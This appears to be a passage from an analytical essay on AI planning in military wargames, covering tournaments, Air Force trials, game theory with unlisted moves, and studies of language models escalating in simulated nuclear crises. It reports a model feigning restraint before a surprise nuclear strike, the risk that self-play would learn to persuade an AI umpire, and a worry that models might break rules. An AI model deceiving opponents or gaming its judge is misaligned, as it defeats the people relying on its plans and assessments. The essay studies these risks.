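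The Mindgame Tournament, the first public contest between Strategy Robot's AI and a large group of service members, began on 1 December 2026 and runs until 1 April 2027. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Marine Corps' announcement of 14 October, which describes simulated battles in Command with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. No results had appeared by 5 December.

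The announcement describes the AI to players as "not a scripted computer opponent" and as using computational game theory to "generate, evaluate, and adapt courses of action". It also mentions integrating "Super Intelligence" into wargaming. That phrase is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI and doesn't indicate how capable the program is.

In some ways this will be a better test than the Stratego matches. Players will have four months, much longer than the three weeks Pim Niemeijer had against Ataraxos. They will also have a language model that reviews their game data with them to help them find their own strengths and weaknesses, so they ought to improve. The most informative figure will be the best players' results in their last few games, after they have had time to study the program. An overall win rate would hide this because it would include everybody's first attempts.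 It would also help to know whether Strategy Robot changed the program during the tournament, since a player who finds a trick in January may be playing a different opponent in March.

The program could also win most of its games without playing better than its opponents if it always commands the stronger fleet. Marine Corps University already avoids this problem in another competition, the Commandant's Cup, where each pair of players fights two games at once and each player commands a different side in each game. Using the same format in Mindgame would separate the program's skill from any advantage the scenario gives one side.

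Even an overwhelming victory would show only that the program plays Command well. The entrants are volunteers and not necessarily expert planners, let alone the experienced red teams the Pentagon wants its planning software to beat. But a bad loss would count heavily against using the program to plan anything more complicated.

### Faster plans in Las Vegas

The most widely reported trials of AI planning so far were the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in 2025. Companies brought their software to Las Vegas to work on the same problems as military personnel.

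The second experiment involved matching the available aircraft and weapons to a list of targets and planning the attacks. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but a general involved in the project said that not all of its plans would work. The Department of War said the software was as accurate as humans, and that two companies had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

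So each of those companies offered about 300 solutions per problem. The Department said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 90 of a commander's 300 plans would be invalid, and the commander would need a way to identify them, so generating plans quickly is useful only if checking them is also fast.

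The problems in the third experiment ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled navy ship that was adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of these "viable and tactically valid". The best software scored 97%.

This comparison favors the software because it sets the best of seven teams' tools against typical human performance. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside its operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because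 the real command networks are classified, the operators also had to use unfamiliar substitutes.

Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of this. The company with the 97% score had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand so that its software could use them. Some of the software's advantage therefore came from careful human preparation, although a real staff could presumably prepare its data the same way.

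Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

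I think the result shows that software can help inexperienced staff avoid mistakes when they are overloaded, but it doesn't show whether software can help an armed force beat an enemy.

Viability is a judgement about whether a force could carry out a plan with the fuel, time and weapons it has. A viable plan can still lose to an enemy who anticipates it. In the shelter game, hitting the same three shelters every night is viable, but it stops working once the crew notices the pattern.

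### Air combat, where simulation carried over

Air combat is the best example of moving a program from a simulator to real equipment. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight companies each flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one fights with guns. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, five fights to none. Goecks and colleagues took the result as a sign that AI could manoeuvre an aircraft more precisely than people can.

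The simulator made the task easier than a real fight by giving the program the other aircraft's exact position, so almost nothing was hidden from it. Heron's program also tended to fly straight at its opponent and shoot, which Air Force training rules forbid because the two aircraft may collide. This gives it an advantage over a human pilot who has spent years avoiding such passes, because a crash in the simulator only means losing a game.

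AI programs developed for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then flew a real jet in December 2022. It was the X-62A, an F-16 modified to let experimental software control it. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but did not have to during the dogfights.

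These flights show that a program trained largely in simulation can safely control a real fighter in close, fast manoeuvres. The 5–0 score came from the simulator, and the Air Force did not announce who won in the real aircraft, so the flights do not show that the program fights better than a person.

Several things about air combat helped. Engineers know how an F-16 flies from decades of measurements, so the simulator's physics was already close to reality. A dogfight lasts only minutes, so small errors have little time to build up and it is fairly clear which manoeuvre went wrong. Most importantly, the team could fly, compare the aircraft's behaviour with the simulator's prediction, correct the software and fly again. Even with good physics in the simulator, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights.

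In similar European tests in 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in practice engagements beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see each other and rely on sensors. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Fights at that distance involve more uncertainty than dogfights, so these tests came closer to the problems that the poker methods address, though they still involved very few aircraft.

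A military campaign has almost none of these advantages. Its course depends on supplies, morale, repairs and political decisions as well as physics, and a staff that loses cannot correct its software and fight the same campaign again.

### Is there a better campaign plan yet?

In late 2026 the Air Force was still describing what it hoped AI would do in large wargames. A year earlier it had asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game, react in real time, and play against people, alongside them or against each other. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said on 30 November that it planned to use the same tools to explore plans for both the American side and the enemy (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

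Niewood also acknowledged that the fog of war, even on the American side, is "not something we really know how to incorporate" in existing games, and he suggested that AI imitations of commanders and operators might help. He wanted the simulated enemy to think differently from Americans wherever a real enemy would. That is a sensible aim for training, but a plan tuned to beat an imitation Chinese commander relies on a guess about what the enemy intends, which is the risk Haywood described.

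The Naval War College's recent Global 21 game shows how far the largest wargames are from self-play. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*. People made the decisions, while computer models helped determine the results of combat and the college tried out AI tools for analysing the game during play. Those nine days produced one playthrough, whereas Ataraxos learned Stratego from 163 million games.

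No published trial has yet shown that a force following an AI's campaign plan does better than one following its own staff's plan. The Army's artificial commanders won simulated battles, the DASH software produced workable plans for short problems, and the X-62A programs flew an aircraft. Live field exercises could test this directly without a war. Two similar units could attack the same defenders in a series of exercises, one with a plan from the software and the other with a plan from its officers, and the defenders could study both plans between rounds. This would be slow and expensive, and a dozen exercises would reveal only a large difference. But vehicles would break down and people would misunderstand their orders, and a plan that wins in a simulator is most likely to fail under those conditions.

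## What happens when the possible moves cannot be listed in advance?

Every program described so far picks from moves that somebody defined beforehand, such as the legal bets in poker or the legal steps in Stratego. Even Command, with its astronomical number of combinations, accepts only the kinds of order that its designers built in. War, by contrast, has an *open-ended action space*, meaning that nobody can list all the possible moves in advance. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at their bases with drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. An equilibrium calculation cannot account for a move that is missing from its list, and a single omission can ruin the result.

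### A strike on the port

Blue can attack in the north or in the south, and Red can defend one of the two. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 where Red defends and 0.8 where it does not. If Blue chooses by tossing a fair coin, its chance of success is 0.5 wherever Red defends. Red can also hold Blue to 0.5 by tossing a coin, so 0.5 is the game value, and a solver would correctly compute an exploitability of zero for Blue's coin toss.

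But both attacks load at the same port. If Red can also strike the port, and a strike cuts either attack's chance of success to 0.1, Blue's guarantee falls to 0.1 however it chooses between north and south. The solver correctly calculated the best guarantee against the two Red moves it was given, but Red had a third.

So far the omission has spoiled only the forecast, since Blue has nothing better to do than toss the coin. It spoils the plan as well once Blue has an alternative. Say Blue can load from several small ports instead, which is slower but succeeds with probability 0.4 whatever Red does:

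| Blue's chance of success | Red defends north | Red defends south | Red strikes the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack north** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Attack south** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Use small ports** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A staff that leaves out the last column will reject the small ports, because 0.5 is better than 0.4. With the column included, the small ports are the best plan, and the coin toss has an exploitability of 0.3.

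Forgetting one of Blue's own moves does less harm than forgetting one of Red's. If the staff list everything Red can do but never think of the small ports, they miss a better plan, but Blue still gets at least the 0.1 they calculated as its guarantee. For the guarantee to hold, only the list of enemy moves has to be complete, but a staff knows less about those moves than about its own.

Poker programs also faced bets that were missing from their models, but they could add each new bet and solve again because the rules of poker specify exactly how it changes the pot. Blue's staff has no comparable rules for determining what a strike on the port would do.

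### Theories of players who miss something

Game theorists have studied conflicts in which the players have different lists of possible moves. In 1977 the operational researcher Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames*, in which each side has its own idea of the available moves and of what everyone wants, and perhaps also of the game the other side thinks it is playing. Bennett and Malcolm Dando later used the method to analyse the fall of France in 1940. In the game as the French saw it, Germany could attack the Maginot Line or come through the Low Countries, so it made sense to send the best French armies north. The Germans saw a third option, an armoured attack through the Ardennes forest.

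In the port example, Blue's game has two columns and Red's has three. An analyst who can see both games solves Blue's first, then finds Red's best response in Red's larger game, and gets a result of 0.1. If Red knows what Blue has overlooked, it can also predict that Blue will load at the big port.

Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo extended the idea in 2006 to games that unfold over time, in which a player may become aware of a new move partway through. In their *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each player does as well as it can in the game it believes it is playing. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Yossi Feinberg's theory of games with unawareness covers longer chains of beliefs about awareness, such as what Blue thinks Red thinks Blue has noticed.

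These theories can answer some practical questions. Suppose Blue's staff have thought of the port strike but doubt that Red has. If $q$ is the probability that Red knows about it, and will therefore use it, the coin toss succeeds with probability

$$0.5(1-q)+0.1q=0.5-0.4q.$$

This beats the small ports' 0.4 only if $q$ is below one quarter. Blue should therefore use the big port only if it is more than 75% sure that Red has missed the opportunity.

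But the calculation cannot reveal the port strike, because a hypergame requires the analyst to have the full list of moves even if the players do not. Halpern and Rêgo also model a player who suspects that it has missed something, by adding a "virtual" move that has payoffs but no description. Blue then has to guess how likely the unknown move is and how much damage it would do. Blue should tolerate a risk of up to 25% if the move would cut an attack's chance of success to 0.1, and up to 50% if it would cut the chance only to 0.3. The small ports may have unknown weaknesses too. Adding a virtual move gives a staff a clear way to record its worries, but no evidence about them.

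A generalised equilibrium also lacks the worst-case guarantee that made equilibrium attractive in zero-sum games. Blue's strategy is a best response to what Blue believes, and nothing limits Blue's losses against moves it has never considered.

### Games with an umpire

Armed forces have long handled unlisted moves with seminar wargames, in which players may propose any action they can describe and an umpire rules on what happens. In one version, the *matrix game*, a player also argues why the action should work, the others argue against it, and the umpire weighs the arguments. In the usual professional arrangement, according to the online security magazine War on the Rocks, two teams write orders and a panel of experts judges the outcome from the available data and its own experience, sometimes with dice.

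A Red player in such a game can strike the port even if the designer never thought of that move. But the umpire then decides the effect of the strike, and one umpire might put Blue's remaining chance at 0.1 and another at 0.3. The game also takes a roomful of experts several days, so it will not be run often enough to calculate an equilibrium from the results.

Language models have made these games much cheaper to run. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which models can play the teams and run the game. It noted that earlier attempts to automate wargames had mostly ignored those without a fixed list of moves. *Snow Globe* (2025), published in a CIA journal, describes a later experiment in which six human players each worked with an AI agent that had a preset temperament.

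The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game held in November 2025 to test whether an off-the-shelf AI system could credibly imitate a state. The system played the adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis, against defence attachés from NATO countries. NATO tried language models in every part of a wargame at once that same month, according to its Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

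Language models are also used as umpires in wargames. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes seminars whose instructors had found strict rules slow and distracting. A few seminars then tried a simpler exercise that drew on the free umpiring of the old Prussian wargames, and used language models to speed up the rulings.

A model that can umpire a turn in seconds could umpire a million games, so it might be possible to train a planning program by self-play in an open-ended game. I expect this would go wrong, because self-play rewards whatever wins, and the umpire decides what wins. Over millions of games, the program would probably learn to write orders that sound convincing to that umpire, including orders that no real force could carry out.

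### Cicero combined talk with a list of moves

Cicero, which Meta's researchers described in *Science* in 2022, was the first prominent program to combine free-form language with game solving. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, then reveal their orders at the same time. No agreement is binding, so a good player has to find allies and judge when they will betray him or her.

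Cicero first predicted what each player would do, based on the board, the conversation so far and how people had behaved in past games. A planning algorithm then looked for better orders for every player, with a penalty for straying from those predictions. The penalty resembles the restraint on Ataraxos's search, but it kept Cicero close to human play, because an agent that had learned only from self-play would misjudge human allies. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the planned orders, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

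In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Like Pluribus, it has no guarantee of strong play, so the evidence for its strength is this record.

Cicero could send any message to other Diplomacy players, but it could give only the orders the game allows. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit or carry an army across the sea, and fixed rules settle every clash. The planning algorithm therefore always had a complete list of orders and exact results for each combination. Conversation changed only its estimate of which orders the other players would choose. A military version could likewise use language to guess whether an ally will keep a promise, but it would still need another source for the list of possible actions.

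### How language models behave in a crisis

More recent experiments put language models in charge of countries. These experiments measure how the models behave, and most do not test whether the model would beat a capable opponent.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in an imaginary confrontation with China near Taiwan, first on the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon and then on how to respond after it accidentally killed Chinese militia. The models played the same scenario separately, 80 times for each set-up, by simulating a discussion among six advisers.

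The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for nine. This means only that a statistical test found no clear difference, so the figures probably overstate how closely the models resembled the human teams. The simulated advisers also agreed with one another far too easily. Describing all of them as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their decisions. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the test with extreme personalities is easy to repeat on newer models.

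The scenario was designed to have no best action, so the experiment could show whether a model resembled the experts, but not whether the model or the experts gave good advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

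At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear attacks into it. The menu included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose one in 329 turns. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, adds that a model facing tactical nuclear use backed down only 25% of the time.

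Deadlines seemed to change how GPT-5.2 played. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change.

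In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a record of restraint, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19. Gemini had just cited that record in predicting that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons. Gemini wrongly assumed that its opponent would repeat its past behavior, like an attacker who aims at the roadside shelter because the crew has always used it.

All three of Payne's models have stronger successors, and the rates may not apply to them. The result also provides limited evidence about unlisted moves, because the models chose from a menu of 30 actions and could not invent a new attack or a way out of the crisis.

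In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. At first the players also set their own goals, and they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. Giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

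Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because they learn from writing about strategy that dwells on threats and deterrence. League and Dawson suggest that the objective matters more. Their comparison partly supports this, because the moves were free-form in all three cases and nuclear use appeared only when Red received its goal. But they ran each case only a few times, and they say they cannot rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation. They also cannot tell whether their first two cases were calmer than Payne's because the moves were free-form or because the players had no set goal. Running the same crisis with and without a menu of moves, and with and without a set goal, a few hundred times each, would largely settle the matter and would be inexpensive with language models as players.

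*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed some models' decisions. Different choices on different runs are not necessarily a fault, since a mixed strategy also produces them. But the probabilities in a mixed strategy should depend on the situation, not on how it is phrased.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of language. Nine models receive the same history of an escalating dispute and make only the final decision. Only their side has nuclear weapons, and a launch wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. Some models recommended the launch far less often in Japanese than in English. A solver would launch every time, in any language, because the rules attach no penalty to it. A model that does not launch is using values that are not in the payoffs. People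 may want that from an adviser, but they cannot then treat the model's choice as the solution to the game.

### What the trials of AI planning counted

Official trials of AI-drafted plans, such as the Air Force's DASH experiments, have mostly measured speed, the number of options and the share that experts judged workable. In the second DASH experiment, after two weeks of development, the software produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. After the third experiment, the director told Breaking Defense (2026) that his team had seen no hallucinations (invented facts).

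The number of options is a poor guide to whether a staff has overlooked something. In the second experiment, every option combined aircraft, weapons and targets from lists given to the software. A staff could receive 300 workable ways to carry out the northern attack and still not learn that the port is vulnerable. Experts who grade plans one at a time would probably not notice either, because each plan looks sound by itself.

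To measure this directly, the organisers of a trial could prepare a secret set of surprises that a capable enemy might spring in each scenario, then count how many the staff anticipate with and without the software. None of the published DASH figures measures anything like this.

Thunderforge is a larger project, run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit with the company Scale AI, for the American commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it was meant to draft operations plans, automatically simulate different courses of action and compare their risks. Defense One (2025) reported that in May 2025 the Indo-Pacific command was preparing to use it in part of Pacific Sentry, an exercise that helps certify the command's forces as ready for combat. The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning*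 describes what may be Thunderforge's most useful function, the dull work of gathering logistics data, which can take staffs hundreds of hours on old computer systems.

The only published performance figure for Thunderforge comes from its vendor, Scale AI. Its advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* says that AI agents shortened planning time by 36% but does not explain how the figure was measured. The figure is worth following up and is not absurdly high. It is far smaller than the speed-ups in DASH, as one would expect if drafting options is only a small part of planning. The Army is also testing COA-GPT, a language-model planner meant to shorten the process from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

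Scale AI's marketing paper *Agentic Warfare* promises systems that "deliver every option" before the enemy acts. Nobody could check that promise in an open-ended action space, because there is no complete list of possible moves to compare the options with.

### Should anyone rely on these games?

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game as professionals do. Cohen argues that analytic wargames exist to study how people decide, and that people bring grudges, favourites and bad memories to the game. A language model brings none of these, knows more than any human adviser could, and treats the game as a task to complete, whereas people play with survival in mind. Cohen also worries that a model told to win might break the rules or fail to keep a secret.

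Panda and Reddie make a narrower version of the argument, about nuclear crises. They say that a game between models produces data about models and provides little evidence about a crisis that humans control.

These are strong objections to using models as stand-ins for human leaders, and the failure of Lamparth and colleagues' personality test supports them. They are weaker objections to using a model to look for plans. A staff that wants to know whether the port is vulnerable can use a model's suggestion even if the model lacks human emotions such as resentment. Cohen also makes an exception for a future in which models make strategic decisions themselves, because researchers running a game between models would then be studying the actual decision-makers.

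Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, are much more impressed by the technology, which is why they worry about it. They reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games by how much creativity each allows its players and umpires. They think language models are quickly approaching expert level in strategic planning and will eventually pass it. Armed forces already use the models' output to think about real decisions, so the researchers want more study of whether people can understand and explain the advice before relying on it. I think that is harder when the umpire has more freedom. An analyst can trace a win in a game with fixed rules back through those rules, but has only the model's explanation if a model both wrote the plan and ruled that it worked.

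Supporters reply that models widen the range of possibilities people consider. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the think tank CSIS, concedes that games cannot predict the future but says they are useful for exposing trade-offs and exploring unlikely disasters. It adds that a typical analytic game for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so few people get to play. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggests using models to imitate adversaries and confront players with viewpoints unlike their own.

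This is the best case for the technology, and the port example shows why. Naming one real enemy option is enough to expose a false guarantee. If a tool suggests 50 enemy moves and 49 are silly, the staff spend an afternoon reviewing them, but the remaining one may save the campaign. So a model can be useful for suggesting moves long before anyone should trust it as a player or an umpire. The danger is that the staff will treat its list as complete. Models learn largely from what people have already written, including the doctrine that the staff studied, so they may well miss the same things the staff do.

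### From a suggestion to a solution

A language model can write a fluent description of a strike on the port, with a timetable and a list of units. Before a solver can use the idea, somebody has to confirm that Red has missiles with enough range, estimate how the strike would affect each of Blue's attacks, and work out how Blue could respond. For instance, Blue might move air defences to the port, which adds a row to the table. Red may have a counter to that, which adds another column.

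The double-oracle method, which keeps adding best responses to a small game until neither side can improve, is one way to organise the search for new moves. A language model could propose the moves and a solver could recompute the equilibrium after each addition. But the proof that the method reaches an equilibrium assumes an exact search for best responses. If a language model does the searching, the method stops when the model finds no better move, even if one exists.

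Language models can also write the game itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) has five language models turn descriptions of games into rules that a computer can run. It checks whether the rules run without contradictions, and separately whether they have the same structure as a correct version of the game. Rules can pass the first check and fail the second, and a solver will still solve the incorrect game. The second check can't be done for a war, because nobody has a correct version to compare with.

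Even in a game with known rules, the ability to make legal moves is a poor guide to skill. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small, cheap models on a newly invented strategy game, so the models could not have learned good play from the internet. Language models that could choose only legal moves still lost to a player who moved at random. Two agents built on "decision models" (the benchmark's term) beat the random player in 80% and 100% of 50 games. The best language models are far stronger than the ones in this test, but a military staff would still have to play the game out to find out how well they play.

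Estimating a new move's effect accurately matters as much as thinking of the move. Blue should switch to the small ports only if a strike would cut its chance at the big port below 0.4. If an umpire estimates that chance at 0.1 when it is really 0.45, Blue will switch and settle for 0.4, although the coin toss would have guaranteed 0.45. The staff's plan would then be worse even though its list of moves was more complete.

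## What happens when the model of the war is wrong?

A wrong estimate of the port strike's effect is one case of *model misspecification*, which is any difference between the game a program solved and the situation in which someone uses the strategy. Some differences are wrong numbers, such as an incorrect missile range or runway repair time. Others are structural errors, in which the model gives the enemy the wrong moves, information or aims. With a simple correction, a solver's guarantee still holds when the payoffs are slightly wrong, but a structural error can invalidate it completely.

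### What a wrong number costs

Write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for Blue's true average payoff when Blue uses strategy $\sigma$ and Red uses $\tau$, and $\hat u(\sigma,\tau)$ for the payoff in the model. Suppose the two never differ by more than $e$. If the model guarantees Blue at least $v$ whatever Red does, then

$$u(\sigma,\tau)\ge\hat u(\sigma,\tau)-e\ge v-e\quad\text{for every }\tau.$$

So Blue's guarantee falls by at most $e$. If $v$ is the model's game value, no strategy can guarantee more than $v+e$ in reality, so the solver's strategy guarantees at most $2e$ less than the best one.

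In the shelter game, suppose a warhead destroys the shelter it hits only 95% of the time. The model's payoff for a hit is then 0.05 too high, and its payoff for a miss is correct. The formula gives the attacker a lower bound of 25%, and the actual figure is 28.5% (0.3 × 0.95).

But $e$ measures the error in the result of the whole campaign, and small errors along the way can add up to a large one. Suppose a landing needs 20 things to go right, one after another. If the simulator gives each a 99% chance, the landing succeeds 82% of the time. If the true chance is 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. An error of four percentage points in each estimate therefore produces an error of 46 points in the result.

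The proof also assumes that both sides have the same strategies in reality as in the model. A missing move breaks this assumption, as the port strike did, and so does a mistake about who knows what. Suppose a spy tells the attacker which shelter the crew is using. The attacker now has a strategy that the model does not contain, "hit the shelter the spy names", and the attack succeeds every time instead of 30% of the time. This happens even though the model's payoffs, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, are still correct.

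A mistake about aims does a different kind of damage, because the solver's guarantee then applies to the wrong goal. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives an example from the US-Israeli war on Iran. With help from AI-enabled software, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes bring victory. A count of targets is a poor payoff for a solver to maximise, though the war's course does not prove that other software would have done better.

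### A battle that turns on one number

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If side A has $A$ units left and side B has $B$, their numbers fall at the rates

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bB,\qquad\frac{dB}{dt}=-aA,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Throughout the battle the quantity $aA^2-bB^2$ stays constant, which is why analysts call this the *square law*. With equal weapons, 100 units against 80 gives $100^2-80^2=3{,}600$, so when B's last unit is gone, A still has 60. The larger side loses only 40 because its advantage in firepower grows as the battle goes on.

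If B's units are $r$ times as effective as A's, B, the smaller side, wins when $r\times80^2$ is greater than $100^2$, or when $r$ is above 1.5625. Lanchester also described a *linear law* for battles fought as single combats, in which the larger side's extra fighters have to wait their turn. Under that law, B wins when $r$ is above 1.25.

| Effectiveness of B's units relative to A's | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
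|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A wins with 60 left | A wins with 20 left |
| 1.4 | A wins with 32 left | B wins with 9 left |
| 1.7 | B wins with 23 left | B wins with 21 left |

A staff that uses the square law and estimates $r$ at 1.4 will expect a comfortable victory. If the true figure is 1.7, the estimate is off by less than a fifth, but side A loses its whole force. With a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, $e$ is then at its maximum. The middle row shows an error of structure, where a staff that knows $r$ exactly still predicts the wrong winner because it picked the wrong law. Chance and early retreats blur these thresholds in real battles, but an outcome can still depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

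### How well do combat models match real battles?

In December 1989, scientists who built military simulations met at the research institute RAND. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) reports their conclusion that the Pentagon's approach to combat models was "fatally flawed". The department spent a lot on cataloguing each side's units and very little on checking its assumptions about combat.

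Many detailed models produced loss rates far higher than any in the historical record. Large wargames led officers to believe that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise, speed and flank attacks. Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster. When NATO wanted to know in 1989 how small a force it could safely keep, analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the available models dealt almost entirely with defence.

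Davis and Blumenthal still wanted models, but better ones. They point out that the raw ratio of forces has historically been unrelated to the outcome of battles, but that the records make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation and training. Some of those values may be unknown before the battle, so the models are sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at making the prediction a planner needs.

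The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) revived these complaints, which it traces to a 1975 RAND study that called for moving talent from building models to testing them. In 1980 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "relatively primitive".

Researchers have tested Lanchester's equations more often than most models. In 1954 J. H. Engel matched them closely to American troop strength on Iwo Jima, but he chose the loss rates after the battle. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tried several versions on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and none consistently did better than the others. The records therefore gave no basis for choosing between the laws, even though different laws can predict different winners. According to the Dupuy Institute's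 summary of his work, the political scientist Stephen Biddle also concluded that nobody had found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

Forecasting a war is a harder test of a model than fitting old records. In December 1990 Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a combat model to estimate that expelling Iraq from Kuwait would cause roughly 3,000 to 16,000 American casualties. The model predicted the right winner, as almost everyone did, but even its lowest casualty estimate was about five times too high. The war killed 148 Americans in action and wounded fewer than 500.

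Recent public tests are hard to find. The Dupuy Institute's *Engaging the Phalanx* discusses a December 2018 article in which three Army analysts addressed the institute's criticism, so the argument was still going on nearly 30 years after the RAND meeting. The Pentagon's rush to adopt AI leaves less time for testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, and that it has not expanded its capacity to evaluate them to match.

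### Why a solver makes errors worse

A solver that compares millions of plans in a flawed simulator is more likely to run into the flaw than an officer who compares three. Even when the simulator has no consistent bias, the plan that scores best is usually overrated, and the overrating grows with the number of plans compared. For example, if 1,000 plans would each really succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest-scoring plan will typically show a success rate of about 66%. With a million such plans, the top score will typically be about 74%, although that plan is no better than the others.

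Real plans differ in quality, so the plan with the highest score is usually still a good choice. If the plans' true success rates vary as much as the errors in their scores, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Random errors like these mostly make a commander too confident. A consistent flaw is more dangerous because a solver can produce many plans that depend on it.

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player spent a trillion credits on warships. Eurisko ran simulated battles overnight under the published rules, and Lenat sorted through the results each morning. Human players mostly brought a modest number of large, versatile ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won the tournament.

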